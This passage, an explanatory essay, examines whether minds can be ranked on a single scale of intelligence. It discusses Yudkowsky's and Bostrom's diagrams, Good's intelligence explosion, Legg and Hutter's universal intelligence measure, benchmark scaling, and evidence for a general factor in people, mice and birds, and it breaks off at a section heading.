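# Is Intelligence a Single Scale, and Can a Fast Mind Below Human Level Be Dangerous?

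## The idea of a single scale of intelligence and the arguments that use it

The single-scale view of intelligence, also called the linear model, is the idea that all minds, whether animal, human or machine, can be ranked in one order from less to more intelligent. Much of the writing on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) relies on this view, often without stating it. Its best-known illustration is a horizontal line with a mouse near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Albert Einstein. The line continues to the right of Einstein, beyond any known creature.

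Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, drew this line in his lectures and explained it in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He wrote that people deal only with other people in everyday life, so they picture a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein. He thought this parochial, because both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while the design of a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from theirs. A chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. Yudkowsky therefore drew them almost touching, and filled the long stretch to their right with things from science fiction, such as a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet.

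The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. As Yudkowsky tells it, they disagreed about the spacing of the marks, and neither questioned the line itself. Yudkowsky bases his spacing on the distance between brain designs, but the line is supposed to rank intelligence. A mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so shared parts do not show how far apart two minds are in what they can do.

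Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the same picture in *Superintelligence* (2014) and also compared it to a railway. Human-level machine intelligence is one stop, superhuman intelligence is the next, a short distance along the tracks, and the train will probably rush through "Humanville Station" without slowing down. The picture has force because Bostrom links intelligence to power. In a 2009 essay he had argued that humans owe their dominant position on Earth to their brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. The book adds that fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation separated our ancestors from the other apes. If a small move to the right on the scale gave one species so much control over the rest, a machine further to the right might gain similar control over people.

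Recent work still uses a single scale of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, places AI on a "continuum of machine intelligence". Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is one point on it, a superintelligence more capable than large organisations of people is further along, and a theoretical ideal called Universal AI is at the end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a single scale for measurement. Its statistical model gives each AI system one capability score and uses that score to explain the system's results on many tests. The paper notes that this is a simplification, since one system may beat another at coding and lose to it in a different domain.

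### What "linear" means here

"Linear" in this debate describes the ranking of minds on a single scale, not how quickly AI improves. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, who reject the single scale, make this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Someone who expects machine intelligence to grow exponentially still holds a linear model in their sense, because a curve of intelligence over time uses the single scale as its vertical axis. If minds have no common order, particular abilities could still improve rapidly, but there would be no single quantity called intelligence to plot.

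Yudkowsky's drawing has no time axis, but many readers took the short gap between the village idiot and Einstein as a forecast that machines would cross it very quickly. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long the crossing would take. That correction doesn't settle whether the two men belong on a line, or how much room there is beyond them.

A mind's speed is another separate matter. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. Faster hardware could run the same minds faster and faster without making any of them a better thinker.

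### From "better at these activities" to "more intelligent"

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument about machines that surpass human intelligence in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

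Good's definition compares a machine with people activity by activity and requires the machine to do better at every one, so it needs no scale. This relation is usually called dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. The step to better machines also needs no scale, and it relies on only one activity, the design of machines. From the phrase "intelligence explosion" onward, Good writes of intelligence as something that a machine or a species has more or less of, and that can grow. A reader can accept everything before that phrase and still ask whether what explodes is skill at designing machines, skill at everything, or some further quantity that lies behind both. The claim about the last invention needs the broad reading, because a machine that was superb at designing computers but poor at medicine would leave people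 with plenty to invent.

Bostrom similarly defines a superintelligent mind as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is looser than Good's wording, because "virtually all" allows people to stay ahead in some domains and "of interest" requires someone to choose which domains count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote this definition alongside a later passage of Bostrom's book that treats intelligence as a single level rather than as performance across many domains. There he places the best current AI far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He then imagines a system that reaches that baseline, goes on to match the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and ends as a "strong superintelligence" vastly beyond it.

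The choice of metric hardly matters while a system is behind on every reasonable one, but it starts to matter when the system is ahead on some and behind on others. The passage gives no rule for that case. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that can be quantified. In a 2019 lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes another of Bostrom's wordings, in which superintelligences greatly outperform the best current human minds, and remarks that Bostrom concedes it is vague. That wording also sets a higher standard, since it compares superintelligences with the best human minds rather than with humans in general.

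### Narrow, general, human-level

Both definitions set superintelligence against lesser kinds of machine, and the names for those kinds carry much of the argument.

A narrow system, such as a pocket calculator, can do only one task or a few related ones, though it may do them far better than any person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car shown a chessboard could not make a legal move. Such systems still rank below people on the single scale because they can do so few things.

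Bostrom defines general intelligence as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. An adult shows it by cooking a meal, disputing a bill and picking up a new card game in one evening. For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, a system's intelligence is more general when it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. By that standard, apes presumably have general intelligence too, and there is no sharp boundary between general and narrow intelligence.

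"Human-level" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can mean roughly as capable as a person at everything, on average, or at one named task. For example, a pupil with top marks in mathematics and a fail in French may have the same average as a classmate who is middling at both. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that even on a single scale, a machine could pass the human level without ever being an AGI of that sort, just as climbers can pass the same height on a mountain by different paths. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and concludes that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

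The school report is also a fair model of an ability profile, which lists a system's levels across separate abilities. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) draws such profiles as radar diagrams, with twenty domains arranged around a circle and a grey ring for human performance. The outline of its imaginary superintelligence lies outside the ring in all but three domains. The outline of a second system, which the paper calls a savant, lies outside the ring in only two. The savant's profile is far above the human level in some abilities and far below it in others. Writers on AI often call such profiles "jagged" or "spiky".

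Writers use "savant" in different senses. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* uses it for anything that excels in only one or a few domains, including a pocket calculator. Schneider uses it for systems that exceed people in at least one ability and fall clearly below them in others. Her sense also covers chatbots with a broad range of skills, and it is more useful for the questions below. The word comes from savant syndrome in people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that many autistic people regard that label as deeply problematic.

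Good noticed this unevenness long before today's chatbots. In a remark quoted on organism.earth, he said that machines had the advantage over humans in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, but not in imagination, where humans were ahead.

### Faster, more numerous, or better in kind

On the line from mouse to Einstein, a mind can improve in only one direction. Bostrom describes three possible forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far outstrips that of any present cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

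*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, explains the differences using a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. At the scale Bostrom has in mind, the speed form is a baker who finishes a wedding cake in a minute. The collective form is a chain of bakeries with thousands of ordinary staff, and the quality form is a baker whose cakes no ordinary baker could produce in any amount of time. The guide expresses less confidence that the collective form is a separate way of being better, since a group may just be a means of working faster or doing better work.

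These improvements cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. The guide suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean. Work that splits into independent parts suits a collective much better, though its members lose time communicating with each other. According to the guide's summary, Bostrom thinks the three forms have different "direct reach", meaning that each is especially good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could eventually bring about the others.

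He also thinks that machines have great potential for speed superintelligence, with components some ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel about two million times faster. But his definition of speed superintelligence starts with a mind that can already do everything a human intellect can. It doesn't cover what the same hardware would do for a lesser mind, a question that the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge raised when he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed.

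### Three open questions

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes two views on whether minds can be ranked on a single scale. Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity with a best possible way of exercising it, so all organisms and AI systems can be ranked by how close they come to that ideal. Pluralists deny that there is one such capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who hold a similar view, argue that possible goals and environments are too many and too varied to be summed without arbitrary choices. Part of the dispute is about whether scores on different mental tests rise together, a tendency that psychologists summarise with a statistic called the general factor.

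A threshold is a level of ability at which something important is said to change, such as machines beginning to improve themselves or people losing the power to stop them. Good and Bostrom both describe such a change in terms of how intelligent the machine is. If intelligence is not a single scale, their warnings might not hold. But they might still hold if a high enough level of some particular skill, such as designing machines, would bring about the change.

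The remaining question is about minds that never reach human level, or that reach it in a few abilities and fall far short in the rest. Such a mind might run a million times faster than an animal's, remember everything it encountered, exist in many copies, and control money or machinery. We cannot tell from its position on the scale of intelligence how far these advantages would make up for its missing understanding, how much harm it could do, or how much it could speed up research.

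## What it would take to rank all minds on one scale

Minds can all be placed on a line from mouse to Einstein only if, for any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent. Mathematicians call such an ordering a total order. Heights form a total order because any two can be compared, and if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. A partial order keeps that second property but leaves some pairs unranked. In family descent, for example, a grandmother comes before her grandson, but neither of two cousins comes before the other.

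Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine uses dominance, which gives only a partial order. For example, three systems might take the same three tests, each scored out of 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total if task 1 counts for half | Total if task 2 counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 57.5 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 67.5 |
| C | 45 | 35 | 55 | 45 | 42.5 |

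A and B both dominate C, since each beats it on all three tasks, so C ranks last under any set of positive weights. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better at task 1 and B at task 2, but weighting the tasks can rank them. With a weight of 0.5 on task 1 and 0.25 on each of the others, A's total is 0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 70, and B's is 60. If task 2 has the weight of 0.5 instead, B wins by 67.5 to 57.5. With equal weights they tie. A leads by 40 points on task 1 and trails by 40 on task 2, so the winner depends on which of the two carries more weight.

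The more tasks we compare, the less likely it is that one system beats another on all of them. If the result on each task were an independent coin toss, one of two systems would beat the other on every task a quarter of the time with three tasks, and about once in half a million with twenty. Real abilities are not independent, and the more they rise together, the more often one system will beat another on every task.

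### How much more intelligent?

Even a total order of minds would be only an ordinal scale, like finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, uses temperature to explain the difference. Going from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so a temperature in kelvins can be twice another.

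"Twice as intelligent" therefore needs a ratio scale. So does "exponential growth in intelligence", if it means that intelligence keeps doubling. On an interval scale we could still say that each year's gain was twice the previous year's, because comparing differences doesn't require a true zero. We can't say even that on an ordinal scale. Suppose a machine passes through four levels of intelligence in four years. If we label them 1, 2, 3 and 4, growth is steady, and if we label them 2, 4, 8 and 16, it is exponential. Both sets of labels keep the order, and an ordinal scale gives no other basis for choosing between them.

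Weighted totals also depend on the gaps between scores, not just their order. Suppose the examiner re-marks task 1 so that high scores are squeezed together, and A's 90 becomes a 60 while B and C stay at 50 and 45. The order on task 1 doesn't change, and A and B still dominate C. But with half the weight on task 1, A's total drops to 55 and B wins with 60. Anyone who adds up scores therefore has to justify how each task is marked as well as how it is weighted.

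### One number for every possible agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt to give every mind a single number. They began with an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

π is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons. At each step it chooses an action based on everything it has observed, done and received as reward so far. The environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action, and the rewards define the goal. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that the rewards in any environment never add up to more than 1, so they don't need a separate parameter for how much more early rewards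 count than later ones. E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

E is infinite, so its members can't all count equally. Each environment μ has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit environment about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected answer to "What number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

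The measure puts some simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and the machine gets little reward in other environments. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward would rank above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether our score might be "not that high" compared with some learning algorithms. So even if the formula gives a single scale, it may not put people where the drawing of the mouse and Einstein puts them.

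In theory, Υ is a ratio scale, with a true zero for an agent that never earns any reward. It also has a maximum, AIXI's score, so intelligence in this sense could not keep doubling forever. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

A deeper difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or "reference machine". Jan Leike and Hutter himself raised this objection in 2015. The 2007 paper had already discussed the problem and offered some reassurance. A translation program of fixed length converts one language into another, so switching languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translation program could change that weight by a factor of up to about a million.

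A small change of language can reorder the three systems. The formula gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 if the shortest programs for the three tasks are 1, 2 and 2 bits long. In a language where task 1 takes two bits and task 2 takes one, B overtakes A. Legg and Hutter accept that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines are simple, but they admit that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the right one. Their formula replaces the choice of which tasks matter with the choice of a language, which looks more neutral but still affects the ranking.

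### The case against a single order

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued against the single scale in a widely read essay on what he called the myth of a superhuman AI. He complained that technical people draw intelligence as if it were loudness in decibels, running from a small animal at the quiet end to a genius at the loud end. If that were right, he argued, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and there is no scientific evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember where it has put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concluded that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

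Kelly also compared the ladder of intelligence with the old ladder of evolution. Bacteria, cockroaches and people all descend from three billion years of successful reproduction, so none is more evolved than the others. This comparison proves little, because equally evolved animals can still be ranked on a single trait, as cheetahs and tortoises can on speed. The line-up of animals is a better argument, though it shows only that we have no accepted measure of intelligence. Kelly allows that the animals might have some general intelligence that nobody has yet found a way to measure.

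Kelly expected AI to consist of many separate specialists, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. He pointed out that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at everything they do physically. His expectation now looks too strong, at least for mental work, since one chatbot can do many jobs that used to need separate programs. The unevenness he described has appeared within single systems instead. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, but produced 401 words when its user asked for exactly 269. The post argues that no human upbringing, however strange, could produce a person with this combination of abilities. According to a comment underneath, a newer model got the word count right. But a new model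 can fix one such gap and still have others, and the post's argument depends on the overall combination of abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more carefully by asking what a single score would involve. Someone would have to divide all mental work into types of task, give each type a weight, measure a system's performance on every type, and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. Suppose one such method, "Model X", gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They claim there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

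They also don't think that using human abilities as the standard solves the problem. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. We would think it unfair if a dolphin judged us by how well we echolocate, and they argue that it is just as unfair for us to measure general intelligence by the tasks we happen to favour. They also ask whether recognising objects in a cluttered room belongs in the same score as solving word puzzles. Vision takes a lot of sophisticated processing, so leaving it out would exclude a large part of what most minds do, but including it requires deciding how much it should count relative to word puzzles.

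In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the prominent machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is "actually any good at chess", and answer that he isn't compared with the best computers, and only looks good because other people are worse. They think evolution made us very capable at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we can't see what we are missing.

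Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best on every problem. The theorem is only a limited problem for a single scale, because Legg and Hutter's measure allows every agent to fail somewhere and ranks agents by their average performance across environments, giving more weight to simple ones.

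The chess example supports scales for single tasks, since Carlsen and the programs can be ranked by chess strength without dispute. Ranking becomes difficult when we add a second task. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with a measure of how quickly a system learns new skills. Time is a ratio scale, so "twice as fast" makes sense for any one skill. But one system might learn a language in a week and surgery in ten years, while another did the reverse, and we would again need weights to say which was the better learner. The paper counts only tasks that have "utility" but doesn't define the word.

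### Can we rank minds without exact weights?

Even without a single scale, "smarter than humans" can still mean something. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), uses baseball to explain why. A center fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major league center fielder is far better at each of these than the post's writer, so we can rank them above him without deciding how much running is worth compared with throwing. Similarly, a machine that beat people in every dimension of intelligence would be more intelligent than people. Princeton CITP expects that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will overtake us in one dimension after another, with no single moment when they pass us.

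A reader asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence as well as we know those of a center fielder. This is a good objection, because dominance doesn't require weights but does require a list of tasks. If the list includes remembering where several thousand acorns are, people don't dominate squirrels. If it includes every environment a computer could simulate, hardly any agent dominates another. Whenever two programs would act differently in the same situation, someone could write an environment that leads both to that situation and then rewards only one of them.

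Legg and Hutter describe a game of this sort. A man points to a series of ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" each time. A player who says yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth round any sensible player is saying yes. But in that round a player who says yes is shot, and a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. We have to leave games like this off the list to keep them from spoiling every comparison, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. So dominance doesn't completely avoid the problem of weights.

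We may not need exact weights. Add a fourth system, D, which scores 95, 90 and 58 on the three tasks. It doesn't dominate A or B, because both beat it by two points on task 3. But A's total exceeds D's only if task 3 carries more than about 71 per cent of the weight, and B's only if it carries more than about 83 per cent. People who disagree about how much each task matters could still agree that D comes first and C last. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar judgement when they describe chess machines and self-driving cars as narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Plausible measures of intelligence may likewise rank some minds in the same order.

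So if every weighting is arbitrary, we can't give a mind an exact score such as 3.56 or rank all minds completely. But we can still rank any two minds on which every sensible weighting agrees. This lets us rank more pairs than dominance alone would, though the result is still a partial order. The pairs we can't rank are mostly those in which each mind is far ahead of the other at something, as with today's chatbots and people.

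Some commenters on the 2025 post defend the line as a rough summary of the whole trend. One expects AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and thinks a single line describes this well enough. Even if the forecast is right, the line works only for the beginning and end of that period. In between, AI would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so someone would have to choose which tasks to count.

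A hospital that wants a system to read X-rays has good reason to give that skill nearly all the weight in its ranking. But the ranking would then measure how useful the systems are for the hospital's purpose, and a shipping company would rank the same systems differently.

### What realists and pluralists assume

Some of the disagreement is about whether there is anything for a scale to measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* describes realists who rank all systems against one ideal. They also hold that one computational process makes up intelligence in every system and that science can discover it. On this view, Legg and Hutter's weights are an attempt to describe something real. The paper points out that weighting environments and adding up the results already assumes that we can compare success in one environment with success in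 another.

Pluralists deny all of this because they think we can understand each kind of intelligence only in the setting where it developed, so comparisons across systems are impossible or meaningless. The paper's example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can answer that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem of finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that this common problem exists only in the mind of the scientist who describes it, and that ants and people are doing different things.

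Neither view fully settles how minds rank. According to the paper, even if there is one best form of intelligence, systems don't necessarily fall in a single line, because different systems might be the best possible for different amounts of time, memory or energy. The table also shows that if the ideal is 100 on every task, A and B both fall short, and which comes closer depends on the weights. A realist therefore needs both an ideal and a way to measure distance from it.

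Strict pluralism has its own problem, which the paper acknowledges. If every way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then almost every surviving species is intelligent, and we learn little by calling something intelligent. The paper suggests that pluralists should ask about other properties instead, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. It also allows for intermediate positions. Someone might believe in one underlying process and still test systems one domain at a time, because nobody yet has a good universal test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also take a middle position. They use one definition of intelligence for apes, chess programs and people, and they are willing to call one system more general than another, which strict pluralists would consider a mistake.

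### The trouble with intervals

Even if we settled all of this and agreed on an order, we would still not know how far apart the minds were. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every current measure of AI has this problem. A test usually gives the right order without giving the size of the gaps. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her 50 per cent better because her score is 50 per cent higher. Nobody knows how marks in the test translate into ability at maths.

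More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88 per cent on a test is two units above one that scores 50 per cent, which is one unit above one that scores 27 per cent. These distances depend on the shape of the curve, and according to the essay, other S-shaped curves fit the data just as well but would space the models somewhat differently. Epoch also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape for every test, and without that assumption the scores could only put the models in order.

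Chess ratings do better, because they convert into a true ratio scale of playing strength. If a player's strength doubles on that scale, her odds of winning double against every opponent, and a strength of zero means she always loses. But most of what we want from an intelligent system is not a contest against an opponent. A model might beat another in a thousand programming contests for every one it loses, and we still couldn't conclude it was a thousand times better at programming.

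METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time has a true zero and can double, and AI has improved exponentially on this measure. But the essay shows that treating time horizons as amounts of capability gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and the next version, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The 426-minute gap would make that one update a bigger advance than everything from the first computers up to Opus 4.5.

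The logarithm of the time horizon, which turns each doubling into an equal step, rises in a roughly straight line, and so does a plain count of the tasks each model completed. That count rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. The essay suggests that the exponential may come from the human completion times used to measure the tasks. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder, so a model that improves steadily would have a time horizon that keeps doubling. This explanation is plausible, though the essay accepts that the choice between calling progress steady and calling it exponential is partly a matter of taste. For an employer who pays by the hour, task length may well be the right quantity to use.

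Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in machine intelligence on any measure. One measure, the time horizon, now keeps doubling, and a longer time horizon is useful in its own right. But to call this exponential growth in intelligence, we would need some reason to think that twice the time horizon means twice the intelligence. Physicists had a similar problem with heat until thermodynamics gave them a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular thermometer, and we don't yet have a theory that does this for intelligence.

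## Whether abilities rise together in people, animals and AI systems

The choice of weights matters less when abilities rise together. If whoever is best at one task also tends to be best at the others, most weightings rank the same minds highest, and a single score loses little information. Psychologists have studied for more than a century how far this is true of people, and researchers have more recently looked for the same pattern in mice, birds, primates and AI models.

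### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. If pupils' maths marks rise in exact proportion to their French marks, the correlation is 1. It is about 0 if a pupil's French mark doesn't help predict her maths mark, and negative if good French tends to go with poor maths. When every pair of tests in a set has a positive correlation, psychologists say the tests form a positive manifold.

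The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern, now called the positive manifold, in 1904 and proposed that a single hidden quantity explained it, which he called g, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) reviews the human evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* before applying the same methods to AI. The pattern appears across different tests, populations and cultures. When different researchers independently put together sets of tests, the resulting versions of g correlate at more than 0.95, and g strongly predicts job performance, education and health.

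Researchers usually measure g with the first principal component. This is a weighted total of the test scores, using the weights that capture as much as possible of the differences between the people who took the tests. The result is a share of the variance, which is a standard measure of how widely scores are spread. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is easy to work out:

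share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60 per cent, of the variance in scores. It would still account for 20 per cent if the tests were unrelated, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. In people, it usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent.

Small samples push the first component's share of the variance up further by chance. Krakauer took the scores of 19 AI models on five tests and shuffled each test's scores among the models, which removed any real connection between the tests. In one in twenty of the 10,000 shuffles, the first component still captured at least 41 per cent of the variance. With only seven models, the figure was 58 per cent. A general factor that captures half the variance is therefore weak evidence in a study of seven models, though it would be good evidence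 in a study of a thousand people.

### Why human abilities rise together

Psychologists disagree about what produces the pattern. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy that every task draws on and that some people have more of. Later writers who also believed in a single cause suggested that it was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, or a particular network of brain regions.

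Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, argued in 1916 that the pattern doesn't need a single cause. Suppose a mind consists of a hundred small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random fifty of them. Any two tests will share about twenty-five processes, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests would account for 55 per cent of the variance. That is a normal result for people, even though the imaginary mind has no general ability.

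Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help one another develop. A child with a good memory picks up words sooner, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading gives her practice in reasoning. Abilities that were uncorrelated in infancy could then become strongly correlated by adulthood without a common cause.

All of these explanations predict a positive manifold, so we can't use the manifold alone to decide which is right. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes the pattern. Thomson and van der Maas accept the first but deny the second. For them, g is more like a share index, which summarises how hundreds of companies are doing but doesn't make any of them profitable.

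This disagreement affects whether a single scale can cover both people and machines. If g is a real capacity, a machine might have more of it than any person, and the line from mouse to Einstein might continue past Einstein. If g comes from the way human processes overlap, or from the way children develop, the abilities of a machine that works differently might not rise together, or might group differently. Even in people, a component that explains 60 per cent of the variance leaves 40 per cent unexplained, so two people with the same g can have quite different ability profiles.

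### Mice and birds

Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice*, looked for a general factor in mice. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later paper from the same group, describes the method. Laboratory mice are often nearly identical genetically, so the group chose a more varied strain to increase the differences between individuals. They gave 56 mice five learning tasks that made different demands on the senses and on movement: associating a signal with something frightening, holding back from an action to avoid something unpleasant, keeping track of their own path, telling smells apart and finding their way around. All the correlations between tasks were positive, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the differences between the animals.

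With five tasks, 38 per cent corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.2. A mouse that did well on one task was somewhat more likely to do well on another, but one result did not reliably predict the other.

Results from this kind of experiment have been fairly stable. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex* reports two further groups of 30 mice, in which a single factor captured 41 to 42 per cent of the variance. The paper acknowledges that 30 animals is a small sample, but an earlier analysis of 241 mice had given a similar factor. In *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, a mouse's general score is the average of its standardised task results, each weighted by how strongly that task goes with the general factor. The score shows where the mouse stands relative to the others in the sample, so it has no meaning outside that group.

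*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* found a different result in wild mice, whose performance on one task poorly predicted their performance on the others. The first component explained 20.4 per cent of the variance, and not all the tasks counted positively towards it. The paper suggests that because these mice depend heavily on remembering where food and shelter are, their spatial abilities may have evolved separately from the rest. It also requires a general factor to explain more than 30 per cent of the variance. This threshold is hard to defend because the share depends on how many tasks the researchers use. For example, with two completely unrelated tasks, the first component would explain 50 per cent.

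*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reviews results from several species. Most of the birds tested have a general factor, as mice and people do. Song sparrows are an exception, with two factors, though their scores were not very consistent from year to year, and unreliable scores weaken any correlation. The review cites Judith Burkart and colleagues' 2017 survey, *The evolution of general intelligence*, as part of its evidence that searches for a general factor have generally succeeded.

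Most animal studies begin by reducing all the scores to one or two components. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) argues that this can be misleading when researchers do it incorrectly. The alternative is to model all the traits together. When Poirier and colleagues reanalysed one set of data this way, they found genetic links between particular abilities that the usual method would have hidden.

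Another difficulty with animals is that we can't tell them to try hard. A hungry mouse may do better on every task that offers food, and a nervous one may do worse on every task in an open space. Either effect would make scores on those tasks correlate positively for reasons unrelated to learning ability.

### Comparing one species with another

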